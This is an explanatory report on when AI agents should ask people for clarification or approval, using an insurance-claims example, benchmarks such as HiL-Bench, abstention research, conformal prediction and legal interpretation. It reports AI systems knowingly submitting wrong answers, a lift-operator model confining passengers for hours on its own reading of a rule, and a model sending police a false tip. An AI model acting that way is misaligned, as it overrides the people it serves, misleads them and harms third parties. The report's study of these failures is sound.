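An agent can find every gap by asking about everything, so the benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines recall, the share of gaps the agent asked about, with precision, the share of its questions that address a gap. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a task has five gaps and the agent asks 50 questions, four of which address four different gaps. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it had found the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been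 80%.

Pass rates collapsed when models had to ask. Here a pass means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Database: all information given | Database: must ask | Software: all information given | Software: must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
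| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These pass rates understate how well the agents asked, because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, which had about four each. If it found each gap independently, it would find all four in about 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, close to the 39.3% it scored. Several small uncertainties in one insurance claim would compound in the same way.

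Most gaps became visible only as the agent worked. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the request and ask questions, but not inspect the database or run queries, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, because they often appeared in the request itself. An insurer whose agent lists its questions before opening the claim file will therefore get few of the important ones.

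Models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked between one and two questions per task, though tasks had almost four gaps on average, and built confidently on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes found the problem and went ahead anyway. In eight of 20 database failures where it had pursued the wrong goal or made something up while the colleague was available, it submitted its answer despite having clear evidence that the answer was wrong. Twenty cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that a model can notice a doubt without acting on it.

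Models can be trained to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified a gap in the instructions, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final bonus equal to the share of gaps found. On tasks held back from training, it asked better questions, found more gaps and passed more often. Training on databases alone also improved its work on software, and training on software alone improved its work on databases, so it had learned more than a list of database pitfalls. But every task in the benchmark has at least three gaps, so a model could improve simply by learning that something is always missing. No task tests whether it would proceed without asking when the instructions are complete.

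Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. These appear to be pass rates over both kinds of task, since GPT-5.4's leaderboard score of 9.7% is close to its figure in the original paper. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper, so comparisons between the two are rough. On the leaderboard itself, the best Claude score is about twice that of Opus 4.6.

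OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes the company's aim of a model that fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. If nobody replies, the model may continue with "sensible assumptions where appropriate". An insurer would want to know which assumptions those are before leaving a question about the word "sudden" unanswered over a weekend.

### Does longer reasoning help?

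Sometimes nobody has the missing answer and the right response is to decline to give one, which researchers call abstention. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected over 35,000 questions without a definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the owner states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without that training. Longer reasoning generally made models worse at abstaining, and they often gave a firm answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

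*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning versions on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their calibration improved steadily as they reasoned, mainly because they tried alternatives and backtracked.

The two results are compatible, because Yoon and colleagues used questions that had right answers and told the models to state their confidence. Reasoning seems to help a model judge how good its answer is, but also seems to make the model less likely to conclude that it should not answer. If that holds for insurance, an agent that reasons for longer might better estimate how old the damp is, but also be more inclined to settle on one meaning of "sudden" when it should have asked.

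The models in both studies are old now, but later work on small models suggests a cause. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters with 83 people, who were clearly better at recognising unanswerable questions. The models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, but they kept reasoning, which led many of them to answer anyway. Training with a reward that penalised reasoning after the model had established whether information was missing improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

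*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) supports this with evidence from a model's internal activity. A probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, could detect a missing premise equally well before and after training, and ten training steps were enough to make the model act on that information. Some of the failure, then, comes from the model not using information it already contains, and developers can correct that part with little training.

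Training a model to recognize questions it can't answer can also appear to work when it hasn't. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), models trained to abstain on questions about a robot's surroundings had learned which words tend to appear in unanswerable questions. They gave the same response whatever the scene looked like, and a simple classifier that never saw the images did just as well. Similarly, an insurer that trained its agent on past escalations might end up with one that escalates whenever a plumber writes "unclear". The insurer could check for this by testing the agent on pairs of claims with the same wording but different photographs.

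More information about a task may help an AI system judge its own competence better than more reasoning does. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents predicted their own scores on a task and were overconfident on average. More reasoning had virtually no effect on their overconfidence, while more information about the task reduced it. The model that knows the most is also not necessarily the best at recognising what it doesn't know. On *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate of guessing wrongly when it didn't know the answer, according to late-2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page.

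### Asking the same question again

If an agent's stated confidence is unreliable, the insurer could instead run each claim through the agent several times and treat disagreement between the answers as doubt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has data for checking when this would work. It contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

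The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The chance of getting a whole group right, with four tries at each of its four variants, averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% on a single try to 63.0% on this stricter measure. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, so everyday work should produce fewer errors. Individual people got 90.8% right on the questions they tried.

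Asking a model the same question repeatedly reveals an error only if the model sometimes gets it right. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, was right at least once in four tries on 83.6% of questions and right all four times on 52.6%. Its answers therefore varied between right and wrong on 31% of questions, so disagreement would expose about two thirds of the questions it ever got wrong. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest, the figures are 97.9% and 97.5%. Almost all its remaining errors were the same every time, so four tries would expose only about one in six such questions. The check is therefore least effective on the strongest model, which an insurer is most likely to buy.

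Varying the question may work better than repeating it. Among the top 12 models, most groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four variants. An insurer could try different crops of the cabinet photograph or word the question about the dark wood in several ways. Asking a second model from another company helps less than it might seem to, because models tend to fail on the same question. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three.

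About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and extra reasoning did little to prevent these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort lifted its consistency on mathematical and symbolic questions from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on visual questions only from 66.8% to 69.9%. This matters directly for an agent that has to tell damp from shadow. The insurer also can't rely on common sense to identify the hard claims, because the kinds of question that were hardest for models tended to be among the easiest for people.

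The models seldom expressed doubt when they gave wrong answers. Anthropic's did so in 39% of those cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Even the 39% is hard to interpret, because Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the same models hedged when they were right.

### A guarantee on average

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a guarantee even if the agent's confidence figures are wrong. Suppose the insurer takes 999 past claims and records the probability the agent gave to the correct answer in each. It ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and finds that the 950th is 20%. From then on, the agent lists every answer to which it gives at least 20%. If it gives 85% to a burst hose and 15% to a slow leak, it lists only the burst hose and goes ahead. If it gives them 70% and 30%, it lists both and the claim goes to an adjuster.

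The list will contain the right answer at least 95% of the time if the new claim comes from the same mix as the old ones. The new claim is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of landing in the first 950. This argument depends only on the order of the figures, so the agent's 85% doesn't have to be accurate. A worse agent will produce more lists with two entries and escalate more claims, but the guarantee will still hold.

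However, the 95% is an average over all claims and does not guarantee that level of accuracy for any one of them. If nine claims in ten concern burst pipes and the rest are electrical, the list can be right for 97% of the burst-pipe claims and only 77% of the electrical ones and still reach 95% overall. The insurer can set a separate cut-off for each type of claim, provided it has enough records of each and has thought of the distinction that matters.

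The average also includes the claims that the agent escalates because its list contains both answers, and such a list can't be wrong. If 40% of claims get such a list, every error falls among the other 60%, which the agent settles alone, and up to 8.3% of those can be wrong. At £5 a review and £100 an error, the insurer wanted no more than 5% of them to be wrong.

The guarantee also no longer holds when the mix of claims changes. After the first hard frost in years, burst pipes in unheated lofts may make up half the new claims but almost none of the old 999. A new claim is then not guaranteed to be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The insurer can repeat the procedure with recent claims, but only once it knows how they turned out.

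### Errors that nobody has recorded

All these remedies rely on errors that someone has already found. Suppose a manufacturer starts coating its hoses with a sealant that stains wood dark within hours of a leak. In every claim the agent has seen, dark wood meant weeks of damp, so it is 98% confident in refusing to pay for the cabinet. Recalibration would leave that figure almost unchanged, because the old records support it. More reasoning would start from the same false premise, and a second model trained on similar material would probably agree. The agent has no data showing that wood can darken this quickly, so it has no reason to doubt its conclusion or ask about the sealant.

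Useful signals therefore have to come from outside the agent's judgement. A moisture meter measures the wood directly, so its reading doesn't depend on what dark wood used to indicate. Software that compares each claim with past ones can flag an unfamiliar brand of hose even when the agent is confident, but only if somebody recorded the brand. The insurer may also learn of a frost warning or a product recall before it shows up in any claim, and can raise the threshold by hand that morning.

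Results are the other outside signal, but the insurer hears about some errors more often than others. A homeowner may appeal a wrong refusal if she has the time and suspects a mistake, but hardly anyone reports a payment that was too generous. If adjusters see only the claims that the agent escalates, they will learn only about the errors it suspected. To find the others, the insurer has to send an adjuster to a random sample of the kitchens that the agent was sure about. The adjuster would eventually find the stained wood, but only after the agent had refused some of the other claims.

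## When does following an instruction turn into deciding what it means?

Suppose a smart water meter removes all doubt about the facts of an insurance claim. A pipe under the sink began leaking at six on Friday evening, and the homeowner returned three days later and shut off the water. It is clear how much water escaped and what it damaged, but the agent still has to decide whether the damage was "sudden". It can follow the policy without deciding what that word means only if every reasonable reading leads to the same payment.

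Courts have faced almost the same question and disagreed. In *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2021), New Jersey judge James Ferrelli found no material dispute about the facts of a couple's water damage claim against Allstate. The policy covered "sudden and accidental" loss but did not define "sudden", which can mean either unexpected or abrupt. Allstate's expert blamed a long-term leak, so the couple would win only if "sudden" meant unexpected. Ferrelli chose that meaning because New Jersey courts read an ambiguous policy in favour of the insured.

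In California, Justice Segal reached the opposite result in *Brown v. Mid-Century Ins* (2013). A corroded hot-water pipe had leaked under a house for a month or two by the owners' account and for five months by the insurer's. The owners' expert argued that the pipe wall had given way in a fraction of a second. Segal held that "sudden" has a temporal element, so water that escapes for months is not a sudden discharge, however quickly the hole opened. A dishwasher hose that breaks in mid-cycle would cause a sudden discharge. Even one day may be too long. In *Robert S. Biller v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2012), the owners had left a garden hose running for about 24 hours. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals called the disputed policy term unambiguous and denied coverage. The flooding was not "sudden and accidental", according to a summary by the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation.

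The policies' wording explains part of the difference, since Mid-Century's expressly excluded slow or constant leaks and Allstate's left "sudden" undefined. But Segal also relied on earlier California decisions about the word, and both judges appealed to the plain meaning of the policy.

### A clear core and a disputed edge

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this feature of general words in 1958, in a passage quoted on Harvard's *Legal Theory* page. He imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart wrote that a word must have a "core of settled meaning", surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". For "sudden", the hose that breaks in mid-cycle belongs to the core, and the three-day leak is somewhere at the edge.

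Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, replied with the example of a military truck from the Second World War, set on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) lists some of the variations that lawyers have added since, including an ambulance and a wheelchair. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller used the truck to argue that the language of a rule can never settle a case by itself. The truck is a vehicle, but keeping the park quiet and safe doesn't require removing a monument. This is probably the more dangerous kind of case for an AI agent, because the word fits and nothing prompts the agent to stop. If the agent checked with a person only when a word was doubtful, it would ask about the bicycle but have the memorial towed without asking.

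An insurer could remove many of the borderline cases by replacing "sudden" with a number, such as cover for leaks of up to 72 hours. Lawyers call a precise instruction like this a rule and a broad one like "sudden" a standard. A rule is easier to apply consistently, but under this one the insurer would pay for a leak of 71 hours and refuse one of 73, which is hard to justify to the second homeowner. The insurer would also have to establish when the leak began, which is a question of fact rather than meaning, and most homes have no smart meter to record it.

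A standard adapts better to unforeseen cases, but it leaves more to the judgment of whoever applies it. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues argue that whether to use one depends on the protections against misreading. Courts have appeals and published reasons, but an AI system trained on written principles usually has no equivalent, so broad wording is riskier in that setting.

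Drafters also like broad wording because it can win support from people who disagree, since each can hope for their own reading. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, looked for this effect in four large online discussions of public policy and found no reliable sign that ambiguous proposals won broader support. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that even a content policy that clearly defines "harmful content" can fail to settle how harmful a post must be before a moderator removes it.

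### The lift that stayed shut

He and colleagues begin with a conversation in which GPT-4 plays a lift operator. It must follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. An earlier passenger has mentioned a deadly virus and an order to stay indoors. A couple then gets in and insists on going to the lobby.

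The model closed the doors and kept the lift where it was. Eight hours later, after the couple had yelled and called for help, it decided to keep them there. After another eight hours, with one of them crying, it decided the same but now suggested informing the building's management or the emergency services. According to the paper's introduction, the model eventually released the couple, but the printed dialogue ends with the doors still shut.

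The model's first answer included the statement that imprisonment "can also be interpreted as harm", so it already contained both readings of the law, which led to opposite actions. The model should have asked someone then, but it applied its own reading for sixteen hours before it suggested telling anyone.

### Measuring disagreement about a rule

To find out how often readers disagree about a rule, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models. They drew 5,000 scenarios from real conversations between people and a chatbot. A panel of five open models from three families judged whether the chatbot's reply complied with a rule. The panel stood in for a set of "reasonable interpreters", whose readings must be based on the text, logically supported and free of contradiction.

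In a screening of all 56 rules on 1,000 of the scenarios, 20 rules divided the panel in more than half of the cases tested. A rule requiring replies to clearly recognise a right to equality divided the panel in 94% of cases, while a rule against torture and cruelty did so in 24%.

They measured the size of each split with entropy. If p is the share of interpreters who give a particular answer, the entropy is

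H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the answers given. For ten interpreters who split 9–1, this is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47 bits. A 5–5 split gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1, or 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no question allows.

| Split among ten interpreters | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0 |
| 9–1 | 0.47 |
| 8–2 | 0.72 |
| 7–3 | 0.88 |
| 6–4 | 0.97 |
| 5–5 | 1 |

The first dissenter adds far more than the fifth.

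He and colleagues tested two remedies. One keeps the rule's wording and prescribes a method for interpreting it, as courts do. They wrote twelve methods based on legal practice, such as reading a rule by its ordinary meaning or by its purpose, and told every model on the panel to use the same one. They tried this on all 5,000 scenarios with the five rules the panel had disagreed about most.

| What the reply must do | Entropy with no method | With the best method | With the worst method |
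|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The best method varied by rule. For the equality rule, it was to treat anything the rule does not mention as deliberately left out, and for the caution rule, it was to read the parts so that they fit together. Prescribing a method can also create disagreement about cases on which everyone had agreed. An insurer would therefore have to test methods on its own clauses, and even the best methods left a good deal of disagreement.

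The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. In this test, a single model judged each case once with each of twelve methods, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table. Rewriting "Minimize overall threats to humanity" as "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" lowered entropy on the 5,000 scenarios from 0.413 to 0.033. For the four other rewritten rules, entropy started between 0.265 and 0.345 and fell to between 0.016 and 0.096.

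These are large reductions, but some of the agreement may come from rules that demand less. The rule that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture became a rule that it must not "promote or condone" it. A cake recipe arguably breaks the original rule, because it does nothing to oppose torture, but it satisfies the revision on any reading. A majority of the seven people who checked the best revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. They judged some other revisions to be much worse. One automatic rewrite of a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity required every reply to include a song or rhyme that promotes safety. Readers can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song. He and colleagues concluded that people must review rewritten rules.

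### Escalating when the interpreters disagree

He and colleagues used disagreement to improve rules and did not propose it as a signal for calling a person, but an insurer could use their measure that way. It would give ten interpreters the same clause and the same established facts, ask each what to pay, and refer the case to an adjuster if the entropy of their answers exceeds a set limit. Without the same facts, the interpreters may disagree about the age of the damp instead of the meaning of "sudden". They should vote on the payment rather than the definition, because different definitions can lead to the same payment. If a hose bursts and the owner finds it within minutes, for example, the payment is the same under both definitions and the adjuster has nothing to decide.

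There is good evidence that models disagree more often on cases that also divide people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three human coders label texts from 14 political science studies, using identical instructions. In the studies where the coders were more consistent, two randomly chosen models would disagree 7.5% of the time on texts that the coders had labelled unanimously and 25% of the time on texts that had split them. In the other studies, the figures were 8.5% and 23.9%. Nakamura and colleagues propose having people review the texts on which models disagree, which is close to the insurer's test.

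Asking one model to rate the ambiguity of a clause seems to work poorly, though it would be cheaper. Dong and colleagues had people apply 20 university speech policies to real campus controversies. A model's direct ratings were only weakly related to how much the people disagreed. A simulated panel that judged the same sort of concrete cases did better, but its rank correlation with that disagreement was still moderate, at 0.48.

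A vote can also hide indecision. Dong and colleagues asked their raters both whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it. Suppose all ten of the insurer's interpreters say yes when asked whether the clause covers the cabinet, and all ten also say yes when asked whether it excludes the cabinet. The first question alone would produce a unanimous vote to pay. Dong and colleagues' measure counts a rater's own indecision as well as differences between raters, so it would give the clause the maximum ambiguity score for that case.

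The insurer still has to choose the limit. It could compare old splits with its coverage manager's decisions, since the majority in a 9–1 split is not necessarily right 90% of the time. Suppose she sided with the majority in 97% of the 9–1 splits and 80% of the 8–2 splits. If a review costs £5, an error costs £100 and her decisions are assumed correct, the agent should settle a case only when the majority is more than 95% likely to be right. It should therefore settle the 9–1 cases and escalate the 8–2 ones, so the limit could be anywhere between 0.47 and 0.72 bits. With only two possible payments, the insurer could simply count dissenters, but entropy also handles three or more. If eight interpreters would pay in full, one would pay for the floor alone and one would pay nothing, the entropy is 0.92 bits, compared with 0.72 if both dissenters had chosen the same answer.

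### Shared mistakes and random ones

Models with similar training may all agree on the wrong reading. The five models on He and colleagues' panel all leaned towards broad interpretations when given no method. A panel might therefore unanimously reject the claim for the three-day leak because most policies in the models' training data excluded slow leaks, even though this insurer's policy does not.

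One reply is to vary the interpreters by using models from different companies and assigning each a different method. In an exploratory test with one model, He and colleagues found that three or four of their twelve methods captured most of the disagreement, so the panel need not be large. But a panel designed to disagree may do so too often. Courts limit this problem by not counting far-fetched readings. In the New Jersey case, Ferrelli had to ask whether the policy was ambiguous on a "fair interpretation". The insurer could likewise ignore a dissent that has no basis in the wording, though someone would have to check how the agent applied that test.

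Varied interpreters might still all miss Fuller's truck, so the insurer should also have a person check some unanimous cases. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how models apply content rules to images and text, sent non-unanimous cases to experts and had them audit some unanimous ones. If the coverage manager checks 300 randomly chosen unanimous claims and would have decided every one the same way, the insurer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such claims contain a shared misreading. She should see the claims without the panel's answer, to avoid automation bias.

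Disagreement can also come from mistakes. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) sorted disagreements between people and a model about privacy policies into human errors, model errors, and cases in which the model read the text more strictly or more loosely. Only the stricter and looser readings concern meaning. Some of the human errors were oversights, which the study linked partly to one policy being 5,930 words long. Voting removes some such mistakes. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), the majority vote of three human reviewers scored about three points higher than a single reviewer on F1, which combines precision and recall.

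The insurer could therefore run each interpreter three times and count only its majority answer. If the split disappears, it was probably noise. If two interpreters keep giving different answers and state different definitions of "sudden", the clause is probably ambiguous. Weak models need a separate check, because they may disagree only because they fail to follow the instructions. Nakamura and colleagues advise dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other. A split caused by noise is still a reason not to pay automatically, but the lasting fix is a better interpreter rather than a ruling on "sudden".

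### What the law expects of a human agent

People who act for others have always had to interpret instructions. The law calls such a person an agent and the person they act for the principal. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The test is what the agent reasonably understood when deciding how to act. Open Casebook, a collection of free legal textbooks, reproduces the section.

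The law thus expects some interpretation. If you ask a mechanic to fix your brakes, the mechanic can order parts without calling you. Open Casebook's example of going too far is a mechanic who opens a research laboratory to develop new braking technology. Even incidental steps can have consequences that the principal never considered. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports that a federal court cited the comment on incidental acts in a case about roofers who had opened packages of shingles. The issue was whether the terms printed on the packaging bound the homeowners who had hired the roofers.

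An interpretation is reasonable first of all if it matches what the agent knows the principal means. If the insurer has told its adjusters that "sudden" refers to the break in the pipe, an agent that knows this should use that meaning, even if the dictionary definition differs. The source of the meaning matters as well. In Open Casebook's example, an assistant who buys coffee at the boss's expense because of a magazine article probably has no authority to do so, because the idea did not come from the boss. An AI agent is in a similar position if it takes its definition of "sudden" from its training data when the insurer has never expressed a view.

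Because the test applies to the moment of decision, an honest misunderstanding can be reasonable. But an agent that has noticed two readings, knows that they lead to different payments and could easily have reached the principal will find it hard to defend a guess. This suggests that an AI agent should ask when it sees a second fair reading that would change its action, nothing the principal has conveyed favours either reading, and waiting would do less harm than a mistake. The agents in HiL-Bench that guessed at ambiguous requests when a simulated colleague was ready to answer would fail this test.

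The comparison is limited because an insurance policy is also a promise to the homeowner, so the insurer cannot interpret it however it likes. When a policy has two fair readings, New Jersey law applies the one that favours cover. An AI agent there could therefore pay the claim for the three-day leak without asking anyone. It would need a person only when it was unclear whether the second reading was fair.

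### Asking once

An agent that applies the threshold formula to one claim at a time will undervalue questions about meaning. Suppose the agent is 96% sure that "sudden" refers to the break. Its expected loss on one claim is £4, less than the £5 cost of a review, so it goes ahead. But if the reading is wrong, it is wrong on every claim that depends on it. Over 50 such claims the expected loss is £200, which a single answer from the coverage manager could prevent. The agent should ask even if answering took an hour of the manager's time and cost £60.

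This works only if the answer is reused in later cases. Courts do this through precedent, following their earlier rulings in similar cases. The insurer could keep a record of each escalated question with the facts, the decision and the reason for it. The reason matters most, because if the manager writes only "three-day leak, sudden, pay", the agent will not know what to do about a nine-day leak. If she adds that the owner was away and could not have known, the agent can apply the ruling to an owner who was on holiday for nine days, but not to one who watched the leak for three days and did nothing. When the agent cannot tell whether an earlier ruling applies, it can put that question to the panel and escalate again only if the panel splits.

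After several similar rulings, the insurer can write a clearer rule and add it to its advance instructions. Nakamura and colleagues tried this on one of their labelling tasks by sharpening the definitions and adding guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also improved, but two small ones did worse with the longer instructions. The insurer should test a new rule by running the panel again on old disputed claims. The splits should shrink, and the payments should match what the manager decided at the time. The second check is meant to catch a rule like the one about songs, which produces agreement on something nobody wanted.

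Each entry also needs a place and a date, since a ruling that suits California may be wrong in New Jersey and a new court decision can overturn either. Each entry also covers only the question that somebody asked. In IFSO's *The leaky ranch slider and the sudden hole*, a case from New Zealand's insurance ombudsman, a landlord found a hole in the floor of her rental property after a door had leaked for months. She argued that she had discovered the damage suddenly. The ombudsman answered that the cause must be sudden, not the discovery. The agent could not have learned that from a ruling on how many days a sudden leak can last.

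## When must a person be asked however confident the system is?

An agent can be right about the facts and the policy and still need a person's approval before it acts. Suppose the claims agent is 99% sure that the cabinet in the flooded kitchen is beyond repair, and its next step is to have a contractor tear it out and scrap it. At the insurer's usual prices, the confidence threshold is 95%, so by that test the agent should go ahead. But the cabinet is also the best evidence of how long the hose leaked. Once the contractor scraps it, the homeowner will have little evidence left to dispute a finding that the damp was old.

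Some designers deal with this by adding conditions that ignore confidence. Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A2H*, propose a protocol through which agents contact people. Their rule for when to do so amounts to this:

escalate if confidence is below the threshold, or the action is irreversible, or the agent is over its step budget

The budget is a number of steps, not a sum of money. An agent exceeds it by reasoning for too long without finishing, and getting stuck in a loop counts as well. With a 95% threshold and a budget of 40 steps, the rule would treat the claims agent like this:

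| Next step | Confidence | Irreversible? | Steps so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price a new floor | 97% | No | 6 | Go ahead |
| Treat the dark wood as old damage | 80% | No | 9 | Ask: low confidence |
| Have the cabinet scrapped | 99% | Yes | 14 | Ask: irreversible |
| Request the plumber's invoice for the ninth time | 98% | No | 41 | Ask: over budget |

A rule based on confidence alone would have stopped only the judgement about the dark wood.

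Liang and colleagues tried the protocol in a simulated repair of an online checkout service. The agent couldn't tell which of two configuration files was in use, and its confidence fell below the 80% threshold, so it asked an engineer to choose. Later it needed to restart the service. Restarting was on a list of actions that need approval, so the agent stopped completely until the engineer had read the changes and agreed. One staged run illustrates how the rule works but can't show how many mistakes it would catch. The 80% threshold also looks low. With a perfect reviewer, it is right only if an error costs five times as much as a review, and a wrong change to a live checkout would surely cost more.

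An insurer would also want the rule to make the agent ask a person when an action lies outside its authority, when a payment exceeds a cap, or when someone has blocked the route it planned to take. Each extra condition can only add to the adjusters' work. If the rule flags 100 of 1,000 claims for low confidence, 50 for irreversibility and 20 for the step budget, the adjusters will get between 100 and 170 claims, depending on how much the groups overlap.

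### Why high confidence is not enough

Suppose the agent is about to email the homeowner that she can safely switch the kitchen's electricity back on. If the agent is wrong, she could die. Even if the insurer puts the loss at only £1 million, a £5 review gives a threshold of 99.9995%, or at most five errors in a million. To be 95% confident that the agent is that reliable, the insurer would need a record of about 600,000 such emails without an error, which no home insurer has. The agent's stated confidence can't replace that record, because models are often overconfident.

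The problem gets worse as the error becomes more expensive. If the error cost £10 million, the insurer would need six million emails, but it would have no more past cases than before. So confidence is least informative where the possible loss is largest. The insurer needs none of these figures to apply a flat rule that a person must approve any message about electrical safety.

For an irreversible action, the insurer can require the agent and a human reviewer to agree, even if the agent is more likely to be right. By the threshold formula, an agent that is 92% sure should not consult a reviewer who is right only 90% of the time, whatever is at stake, but that formula assumes that the reviewer's decision replaces the agent's. If both must agree and their errors are independent, a wrong action goes ahead in 0.8% of cases (8% × 10%), compared with 8% for the agent alone. The reviewer also wrongly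 blocks 9.2% of cases (92% × 10%), which is worth accepting if a mistaken block only means that the homeowner spends another night without her oven. The 0.8% figure is optimistic because the agent and the reviewer are likely to share some errors.

Asking a person first also depends on waiting being safe, which it isn't always. If water is still running through the ceiling of the flat below, an agent that holds back a plumber until someone approves the cost causes lasting damage by waiting. The insurer has to consider whether the effects of the delay can be undone, as well as the effects of the action. If delay is the greater danger, the agent could take the smallest step that stops the damage, such as sending someone to shut off the water, and ask about everything else.

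### Is an email irreversible?

Nobody can reliably take back an email, but a second email can repair any harm done by many of them. If the agent wrongly refuses to pay for the cabinet on Monday and corrects itself on Tuesday, the homeowner worries overnight. If the refusal led her to give the cabinet away on Monday evening, the correction comes too late. If the agent attaches a neighbour's claim file to an email by mistake, the harm is beyond repair as soon as someone opens the file. The same software sends all three emails, so an insurer that labels "send email" as either reversible or irreversible will be wrong about many of its emails.

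It is better to ask whether the people affected could get back to where they were, and how soon somebody would have to notice a mistake for that to be possible. Software can easily check some of this, such as who is receiving a message and whether it has an attachment, but the content is harder to check. "We will pay for the whole floor" may commit an insurer to thousands of pounds even if its AI agent never touches the payment system. One practical answer is to let the agent send standard letters alone but have a person first read anything that promises money or tells someone to do something physical.

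An insurer can also make some actions reversible. If every refusal letter waits in an outbox until the next morning, an adjuster who spots a mistake that afternoon can delete it. The delay does the homeowner little harm, and it works however sure the agent was, as long as somebody checks the outbox.

Payments raise the opposite problem. Liang and colleagues give transferring funds as an example of an irreversible action, but an insurer that followed them literally would need a person to approve every successful claim, which would remove most of the reason for having an agent. A £40 overpayment costs the insurer only £40, even if it never recovers the money. Irreversible actions are dangerous because their harm has no clear limit, and a spending cap sets one. If the cap were £1,000, for example, a person would have to approve any payment above it. For smaller payments, the insurer would apply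 the ordinary threshold and accept that it will lose some money for good.

### Acts that nobody listed

All of this assumes that someone thought of the action beforehand. In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder. On July 18, the model submitted a tip saying that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the website gave no description of the perpetrator. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal details or send anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

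The site's software marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic notified them on October 7, 81 days after the submission. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

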